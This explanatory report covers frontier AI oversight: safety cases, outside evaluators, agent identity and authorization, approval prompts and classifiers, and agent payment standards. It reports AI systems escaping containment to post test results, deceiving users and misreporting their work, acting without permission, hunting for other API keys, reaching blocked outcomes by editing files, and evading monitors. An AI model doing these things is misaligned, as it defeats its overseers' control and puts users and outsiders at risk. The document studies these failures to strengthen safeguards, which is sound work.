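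Internal use can still reveal problems that earlier tests missed, as it did when OpenAI gave a limited group of employees a model trained to work on long tasks. According to Transformer, the model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results publicly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited use.

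This is a form of staged access, in which a small grant of access produces the evidence for a larger one. Hospitals supervise trainees in a similar way, but patients know that a trainee is treating them. People outside OpenAI had not agreed to take part in its trial, and they could have been harmed when the model got out.

### Rivals and the pledge to pause

A developer that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that does not. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

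Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's framework also lets the company consider releasing even a Critical model if a competitor has already released a similar one.

The argument for these exceptions is that stopping alone may do little good. If Anthropic paused while an equally capable rival with weaker safeguards continued, the public would face much the same danger, and Anthropic would have less influence over the industry. But the leading developers are often similarly capable, so a promise to pause only when a company has a significant lead may rarely apply. Each company also judges for itself how far ahead it is. The exceptions weaken the safeguards most when competition is strongest, which is also when a company is most likely to skip precautions.

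Shared rules could reduce this pressure. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on a series of thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass the check.

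Anthropic's policy has replaced its old pledge with more emphasis on disclosure. The company publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and the measures against them, and roadmaps for its safety work. Outsiders need Risk Reports to examine the developer's argument, but they also need thresholds, which set out in advance what the developer has promised to do, because a company can describe a risk candidly and then decide to accept it.

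Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, which is a written safety argument, before publicly launching a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels. That version also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of the claim it defends, evidence such as test results, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

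Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), want AI developers to write safety cases, as engineers in other safety-critical industries have long done. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough, and they think a developer ought to be able to give one for the systems it develops or deploys. A list of test results is not enough, because the developer might have run the wrong tests, or the results might matter only if some unstated assumption is true. With a written argument, a reviewer can challenge a particular step.

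Suppose the chemist wants to let the research agent buy gloves and glassware without the purchasing clerk. She claims that over the next ten working days the company will lose no more than $2,000 and nobody will get hurt, and she needs four premises to support this.

| Premise | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely orders the wrong product | 300 test orders without a mistake | Real suppliers' websites may be harder to use than the copies |
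| The agent's card cannot pay more than $2,000 in total | The bank declined every test payment above the limit | A supplier might send an invoice instead |
| The agent cannot buy anything dangerous | Its account works only in a catalogue of gloves and glassware | The supplier might add other products |
| The agent will not look for another way to pay | 200 declined payments in tests, with no attempt to get around one | The agent may have recognised the tests |

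The argument has three premises: the agent makes few mistakes, the card limits what they cost, and the catalogue prevents a mistaken order from hurting anyone. All three assume that the agent uses only its own card and account.

The fourth premise is the weakest. After 200 clean trials, the agent could still try to get around up to 1.5% of declined payments. If two real payments are declined, the chance of at least one attempt could be as high as 3%, or higher if the agent recognised some of the tests. This premise also matters most, because an agent that uses the clerk's password is no longer subject to its own spending limit or catalogue.

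More tests would help only if the agent could not recognise them. The chemist would do better to remove the password from the shared folder and require a physical key for the clerk's account. Her fourth premise would then be that the agent has no other way to pay, which engineers can check by inspecting the system.

Developers have tried the same approach to avoid relying on a model's good intentions. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) considers models that might covertly pursue their own aims, and gives example tests of whether a model can reason about such a plan, cause harm and evade advanced oversight. If a model clearly lacks one of the abilities it would need, the developer doesn't have to know what the model would do if it had them all.

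As models improve, it gets harder to argue that they are incapable of harm. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for an imagined model that might be able to cause a catastrophe, deliberately do badly in tests and undermine monitoring. A developer with such a model has to show instead that outside controls would stop the model, or that the model would not misbehave.

OpenAI says that during research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it is less certain of a model's alignment at that stage. As it gives the model more access in deployment, it relies more on alignment and on controls built into the wider system. Arguments about what the model will choose to do therefore matter more as the model gets access to more things it could damage, even though such an argument is the weakest premise in the chemist's case.

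The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI depart from established practice in safety assurance. In industries such as nuclear power, engineers usually start by working out how a design could cause harm, and they update the safety case for as long as the plant operates. An AI developer that starts with a finished model and the tests it already has may produce a tidy argument that leaves out a hazard nobody tested for.

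OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

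A safety case for training is especially difficult to make because the finished model does not exist yet. Developers can test smaller models and earlier versions, but these may lack the ability that causes problems later. The case therefore has to rely heavily on isolating the model and being able to stop the run.

OpenAI's guidelines would also have several senior managers review the case and give each a veto, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026). The managers in charge of training would be responsible for the case, and their performance reviews would take it into account. Individual vetoes make it harder for a majority to override a worried safety leader, though everyone with a veto still works for the company.

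By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that they were slowing its releases.

### The refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the release in late September. In a Wall Street Journal interview that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave two reasons. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users the truth about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

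OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because of how the model behaved, not because of a capability threshold. The company had already released a model at the Critical level. Jain said that GPT-6.1 "didn’t quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

The model had improved in one respect, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), which was that it was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult. An agent that gives up less easily can finish more work, but it may also be less willing to accept a refusal.

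Most of what outsiders know comes from the press. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI confirms that it held GPT-6.1 Astra back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The details about deception and scope come from Jain's on-the-record interview, which makes them more reliable than rumour, but the reports give no failure rates or pass mark. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) adds that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep using the same base model for future versions.

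OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. Without the earlier results, outsiders can't tell how much it had to improve on its predecessor to be released.

The decision shows that OpenAI's own tests can stop a release, even when the company is competing hard for customers. It is weaker evidence about what the company would do if safety and profit clearly conflicted, as they might with a model that pleased its users but put strangers at risk. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back.

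Jain also said that OpenAI has a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. The company may therefore be willing to use models internally that it would not release, even though those models could have access to far more of the company's systems.

### Outside evaluators

A developer that judges its own model has a conflict of interest. It has spent heavily on the model, and its managers may own shares that would rise after a successful launch. But the developer has the best access to the evidence, so simply handing the decision to outsiders would leave it to less informed people.

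In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and then Altman promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that in early October both companies were seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic responded that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

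Some evaluators are now in place. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) describes Anthropic's arrangements as of mid-October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
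| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
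| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to fulfilling the promise. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to those publicly.

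Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker. The first evaluator it announced was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) notes that Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

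OpenAI's agreements fall short of what Altman promised. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues more broadly that OpenAI has too much say over what the evaluators investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR proposed.

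Employees can tell evaluators about problems that no document mentions, so restrictions on these conversations matter. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

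An earlier trial suggests that even limited access can be useful. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. Reuters reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot* (2026) that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions.

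Evaluators also need enough time and people to use their access. Mother Jones reports that outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack had a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Companies may find the last condition the easiest to accept, because they can still protect trade secrets as long as readers know that something is missing. An evaluator's pay and future access should also not depend on a favourable report.

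These measures would improve the evidence for a decision without changing who makes it. None of the announced terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety rules.

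## How agents get access to computer systems

After a developer releases a model, each company that uses it must decide which of its own systems an agent may reach. The chief chemist's company now faces this decision because the research agent has requested read access to the database of past tests. The company must first decide what the agent's account can open, and then which actions the agent may take there without anyone checking them.

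### One request, step by step

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is working out how organisations should handle such requests. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose adapting standards that already control access for people and ordinary software. Under those standards, the research agent could get a test record in five steps:

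1. **The agent identifies itself.** The company has registered it under its own name. An identity service checks which program is asking and issues it a cryptographic identity that other systems can verify. SPIFFE is one standard for this.
2. **It shows on whose behalf it acts.** The chemist logs in, sees what the agent wants and consents. OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people give one program limited access to their account in another, can handle this step.
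3. **It receives a short-lived credential.** This is a token, a piece of signed data that names the agent, the chemist, the database and the permitted action (reading that coating's test records). It expires after an hour.
4. **It acts.** The agent sends its query with the token, and the database checks the signature, the expiry time and the scope before it answers. A query for a customer file fails, whatever reason the agent has for making it.
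5. **The database logs the query.** The entry names both the agent and the chemist, and the agent cannot edit it.

The grant lasts ten working days, but each token expires after an hour. The agent gets a new token every hour while the grant is in effect. If the chemist withdraws the grant, access ends within the hour, and nobody has to find old copies of the token.

Short token lifetimes also limit the damage from theft. With most tokens, anyone who holds one can use it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article, recommends tokens that work only for a stated system and purpose. It also points to a method, DPoP, that ties a token to a secret key so that a thief would need both.

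Companies can do much, but not all, of this today. In October, NIST published ten design principles for agent identity, after receiving more than 600 responses to the concept paper. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and a practical guide is still to come.

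### Borrowed logins

The chemist could skip all five steps by giving the agent her own password. NIST says this practice has quickly become common at work and at home.

Suppose the database log then shows that the chemist's account opened 4,000 customer files at three in the morning. The log would look the same whether she opened them, the agent did, or someone stole the password from the agent's settings and used it. Banks and hospitals in particular need records that prove who took an action, and the log can't provide that proof when a person and an agent share a login.

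The agent could also open everything the chemist can, including files unrelated to the coating. If it misbehaved, the company could shut it out only by changing her password, which would interrupt her work too. Similar problems arise when an agent runs on someone's laptop under that person's account, as many coding agents do.

An API key is a string of characters that lets one program use another. A typical key does not prove who is using it, gives access to a whole service and works for months or years. People leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent can find them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other keys. An agent can therefore access any service for which it can find a working key, so the company should clear out old keys before it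 grants the agent any access.

Websites outside the company have less control over an agent's access. If an agent logs in to a supplier's shop with a customer's password, the supplier may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. Standards bodies are working on credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.

### Least privilege for open-ended tasks

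Least privilege, or giving only the access a task needs, is easier to apply to ordinary software than to agents. An engineer can read a payroll program's code and list the files it uses. An agent chooses its steps as it works, and Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege without being able to fully predict what the agent will have to do.

They leave the question open. One workable answer is to give the agent narrow access at first and widen it on request. If the research agent finds after two days that another product uses the same resin, it can ask for access to that product's cold-weather tests, and the chemist can allow it until the agent's original access expires. NIST's August article mentions an extension to OAuth, Rich Authorization Requests, that can express permissions in this much detail. Older systems often offer only broad roles such as "laboratory staff".

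Even when a company sets permissions file by file, an agent can learn too much by combining the files it is allowed to read. The test records might identify a coating's ingredients only by code, while the purchasing records list chemicals and quantities. An agent that can read both might work out the recipe, even if the company considers neither source especially secret. Booth and colleagues also ask how a company should classify information that an agent has combined.

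Access controls also have a more basic limit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents can stay within their permissions while exceeding the scope of the task. An agent with permission to edit a report might rewrite the conclusions when its user only wanted a typo fixed, and the access check would allow every edit.

### When one agent delegates to another

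Suppose the research agent starts a helper to read 6,000 old test records, and the helper starts another agent to translate the ones in German. The easiest arrangement is for all three to use the research agent's token. The translator would then have all the research agent's rights, and the log would record its actions as the research agent's.

It is safer to give each helper its own identity and a narrower token, so that the translator can read only the German records. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that is meant to carry the original authorisation along the chain and reduce the rights at each handover.

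Limiting a helper agent's rights doesn't show that the user wanted its task done. Anthropic explains that a helper receives the main agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so a task the user never requested looks fully authorised. Claude Code therefore runs an automated check when the main agent hands over work. It runs a second check on the helper's actions before the helper returns its results, because a web page might have hijacked the helper while it was working. If the second check finds a problem, it only attaches a warning to the results, and the helper has already acted by then.

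An agent with few rights can also get an agent with more rights to act for it, which security engineers call the "confused deputy" problem. A sales agent that can't open the test records might ask the research agent to summarise them. The database would receive a valid query from an agent with permission, and the sales agent would get the information anyway. According to Biometric Update, NIST's principles address this by combining measures, including least privilege and fixed rules for deciding access.

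Delegation between companies is even harder because neither company controls the other's identity system. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources out of the first stage of NIST's project.

### Fixed rules and isolated environments

Companies can authorise single actions in four main ways: fixed rules, isolated environments, approval prompts and automated classifiers. Most combine several of them.

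*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order for applying fixed rules. The system first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of safe ones, and sends the rest to a person. Whoever writes the lists sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. Rules like these are fast and predictable. In Claude Code, rules that forbid an action apply even in the mode that skips nearly every other check, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

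Command rules fail when an agent can get the same result another way. A rule against the delete command does not stop an agent from running a script that empties the file. People also write overly broad rules to reduce interruptions. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created their own rules for allowing commands. Many of these rules allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is close to allowing everything.

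A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent's actions can affect. The agent might work on a copy of the files, on a machine that can't connect to the company's other systems. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, cite an Anthropic figure that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, because many actions no longer needed approval. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that in October NIST and two US security agencies recommended machines that are used once and discarded, along with a strict list of permitted network connections. Their advice was mainly for organisations that train and test agents.

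Sandboxes take work to maintain because engineers have to configure each new tool. Every connection to the outside weakens the isolation, and a sandbox can't contain an agent whose job is to change a real system. If the research agent had to correct errors in the live database, someone would have to decide which corrections it could make.

### Approval fatigue

People rarely refuse approval prompts, although these seem like the safest option because a person makes the decision. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports 97%.

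Most of the actions were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They seem to read plans more closely than single commands, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they noticed a danger.

In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described giving up on reviewing agents' requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect habit instead of growing trust. That is another reason for caution about the rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users. One interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent continue another way, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

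According to the August article, users bypassed permission checks from the start in a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions. NIST compares the problem of repeated approval prompts to a known attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person taps "approve" to make them stop.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a tiring reviewer more questions can make oversight less safe. Figures from Anthropic's August study, described below, show how this could happen. Its testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous and evenly spread, and the higher rate applies to the first 50 prompts and the lower rate to the rest. A person who reviews all 100 actions will stop an average of about 1.1 dangerous ones (5 × 17% + 5 × 5%). If a rule sends the same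 person only the 40 riskiest actions, including nine of the dangerous ones, they will stop about 1.5 (9 × 17%), even though they never see the tenth. In both cases, the person misses most of the dangerous actions.

Companies can limit approval prompts to a few decisions so that people will read them. NIST mentions "flight plans", which a user approves before the work starts. The agent then needs new approval only to depart from the plan.

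### An automated classifier

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions before they happen. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and began making it the default in place of manual approval in August. By December, new terminal sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

In the March design, Claude Code let the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without review by the classifier, because programmers can inspect and reverse such edits. The classifier reviewed other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites. It has more than 20 default rules against actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside, turning off logs and changing shared systems.

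The review has two stages. A quick first pass gives a yes or no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower pass reasons about the same information and makes the final decision. When Anthropic tested the review on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second pass reduced this to 0.4%.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic deliberately withholds the agent's explanations and the material the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions hidden in a web page can't reach it directly. However, the classifier can't always check facts without this information. If the agent cancels job "abc123", for example, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent found that job in a list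 or made up the ID.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person resumes making the decisions.

Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

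### Anthropic's August study

To justify the new default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. By these figures, 110 commands, about one in ten, got past both, and adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier's block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

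Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted a project. They may also have wanted to finish quickly. People who know a system well might catch more. The experiment is good evidence that bored or hurried reviewers miss obvious dangers, but it doesn't measure how a careful expert would handle three prompts a day. It also doesn't count false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

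Anthropic then examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only data from users who had agreed to this. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a working database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

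This comparison involves real projects, but nobody assigned users to a mode at random. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so manual sessions may have had more potential for harm to begin with. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If, for example, the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven with auto mode.

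Outside firms ran two further tests for Anthropic. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set Anthropic never saw. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios with hidden instructions, ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without the classifier, so Trajectory Labs' result is mostly evidence about the models rather than the classifier.

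Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, finds it plausible that auto mode is better than constant approval. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Later that month, he reported that a security researcher had defeated the classifier.

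### The independent stress test

Ji and colleagues tested an earlier version of the classifier in April 2026, and it did far worse. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target often was not. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computer where colleagues' jobs had very similar names. For each request, fixed rules determined which jobs, files or services the agent was allowed to touch.

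The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the user's authorisation. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%, 95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions.

The classifier never reviewed edits to files in the project folder, and these accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. In one example, the classifier stopped the agent from cancelling a colleague's job with the usual command. The agent could get the same result by deleting the job from a file that listed all the jobs, and that edit went through. The agent often edited files because it couldn't find the normal command, and Ji and colleagues don't think it was trying to evade the check.

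The other 64 misses did go to the classifier, which allowed 70% of the unauthorised actions it checked. It was more likely to block commands that affected many things at once than precise commands aimed at the wrong target, though differences between the tasks may explain part of this.

| Test of the classifier | Actions it should have blocked | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% |
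| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 unauthorised actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | A clearly dangerous command, shown in 1,053 sessions | 11% |
| Apollo Research for Anthropic, August 2026 | Artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% |

The 81% miss rate does not contradict Anthropic's results, because Ji and colleagues chose cases near the boundary of what the user had allowed. They also used one model, simulated tools and a classifier that Anthropic has since changed. The miss rate should be much lower in ordinary work. The tests suggest that the classifier is good at recognising dangerous commands but poor at detecting when a harmless-looking command is aimed at the wrong target. It has little chance of detecting this when it has no information about who owns what.

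The stress test had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would do better. Someone who asked to cancel her own job might notice that the agent had picked a colleague's, or she might click "approve" out of habit. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. Checks on single actions can also miss harm that builds up over many small steps, and detecting it requires monitoring whole sessions.

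### The database request

The company should approve the research agent's request to read the test records, with limits that work even if no one is monitoring the agent. Engineers give the agent its own account and create a read-only database view that contains only the records for that coating. Customer files are not in the view, so the agent cannot open them with its credential. Its tokens last an hour, and renewal stops after ten working days.

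The chemist should not have to approve each record the agent reads. A single read does little harm, and if she had to approve 3,000 of them, she would learn to click without looking.

The greater danger is that the agent copies trade secrets into a message to a supplier. The sessions that read the records should therefore run in an isolated environment that can connect only to the database and to the service that runs the model, which should be under a contract that covers confidential data. The agent can look for supplies in a separate session. Only a shopping list passes between that session and the others, and the chemist reads it first. She also decides whether the agent may read any other coating's records. That might mean three or four decisions in ten days, few enough for her to consider each one properly.

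Engineers can check most of this directly. They use the agent's credential to try to open a customer file, change a test result and reach an outside website. Every attempt should fail. They also search everything within the agent's reach for leftover passwords and keys. Because these controls follow fixed rules, the engineers don't need 3,000 trials to trust them, but they should repeat the checks whenever someone changes the settings. The company can also run a classifier, as long as the safety of the records never depends on it.

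If the agent also asked to correct the records, the chemist should let it write its corrections to a separate copy. She could then compare the two versions and approve the changes before anyone updated the original.

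## How agents are allowed to spend money

The company can settle the database request on its own because it owns the database, but the $2,000 for supplies also involves outsiders. A supplier must decide whether to trust an order that no person placed, and a bank must decide whether to release the money. Most payment systems are designed for a person clicking "buy", so the supplier and the bank can't easily tell an order the chief chemist wanted from one the research agent placed by mistake.

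### A purchase from instruction to settlement

In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of technical rules for purchases by agents. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. Other parties can check these records and detect any alteration. *Agents of Commerce* describes the three mandates in the original version: an intent mandate for the user's rules (such as a maximum price), a cart mandate for the sale, and a payment mandate.

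AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, released in April 2026, has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and a Payment Mandate covers how it pays. Either can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, authorising one finished basket. The open mandates now record what the user intended.

Suppose the chemist wants the research agent to buy ten boxes of gloves while she is away. Under AP2, the purchase would go as follows:

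1. The agent writes out what it thinks she wants: which gloves, how many, from which suppliers and at what maximum price.
2. She reads these limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved, and confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. This creates two open mandates tied to the agent's own cryptographic key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the key.
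3. The agent fills a basket. The supplier returns a signed statement of the contents and price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates, which both include a short code computed from the supplier's statement. If anyone changed the basket, the code would no longer match.
5. The credential provider, a service such as a digital wallet that supplies the means of payment, compares the payment with the chemist's limits. If it passes, the provider issues a token for this purchase.
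6. The supplier confirms that the basket is the one it signed and that it meets her limits, then sends the token to its payment processor.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to that basket, and the card's issuer approves the payment. The money then settles between the banks as it would for any other card purchase, and the supplier and processor return signed receipts.

If the chemist were present, she would approve the finished basket instead of setting limits in advance. If the agent is buying while she is away and the supplier isn't sure what she wants, the supplier can ask her to confirm the purchase.

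AP2 treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker, so every other party must run these checks in ordinary code, even a supplier that uses an AI agent to talk to customers. Each party checks something different.

| Record | Who checks it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The supplier | The agent may buy this basket |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The credential provider, card network and payment processor | The agent may pay this amount to this supplier for this basket |
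| Open mandates | The same parties, who see only the limits they need | The purchase falls within limits that the user approved |
| Payment token | The payment processor | The supplier may charge for this basket |
| Signed receipts | Anyone examining a dispute | The supplier and processor accepted or rejected the purchase |

The records in this table are limited as evidence. Under one arrangement that AP2 allows, the company that provides the agent signs for the user with its own key, so the bank has only that company's word that the user agreed. Even the chemist's own signature shows only that she approved certain limits, not that she understood them or that these gloves resist the solvent she is using.

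### Mandates, tokens and what people use now

A payment token that works only for one supplier and one amount lets the supplier get paid and stops the agent from spending the money elsewhere, but it doesn't record the reason for the purchase. If the chemist later disputed a $90 charge, the bank could use the token to confirm that the charge was within its limit, but would need the mandate to see whether she had asked for gloves or glassware.

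Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent, a way of presenting this evidence, with Google. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins, says AP2 lets the parties define and share a user's consent, and Verifiable Intent lets them prove it. Verifiable Intent links the user to a cryptographic key, often held on her phone or computer, and records what she allowed. Card issuers, networks and merchants can each check this record without relying on the agent company's private logs. Verifiable Intent also works with payment systems other than AP2.

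These standards are still under development. PPC Land reports that on 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance announced two working groups on AI agents and the donations of AP2 by Google and Verifiable Intent by Mastercard. According to PYMNTS, the payments group will draw on both to write specifications for purchases that agents initiate. Developers can already use AP2, but version 0.2 does not specify how one shopping agent would pass its authority to another or how banks would resolve a dispute.

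Consumers began using shopping agents before the standards were in place. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop and send email, in the United States on 8 September, and The Week's *Muse* reports 11 million downloads in the United States and Canada. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur, analysed Muse's code and found three ways it can pay, according to PPC Land. Muse can type the user's card details into a shop's web form, pay through the shopping platform Shopify, or use Link, a service from the payment company Stripe. Each method prompts the user to allow or deny the purchase.

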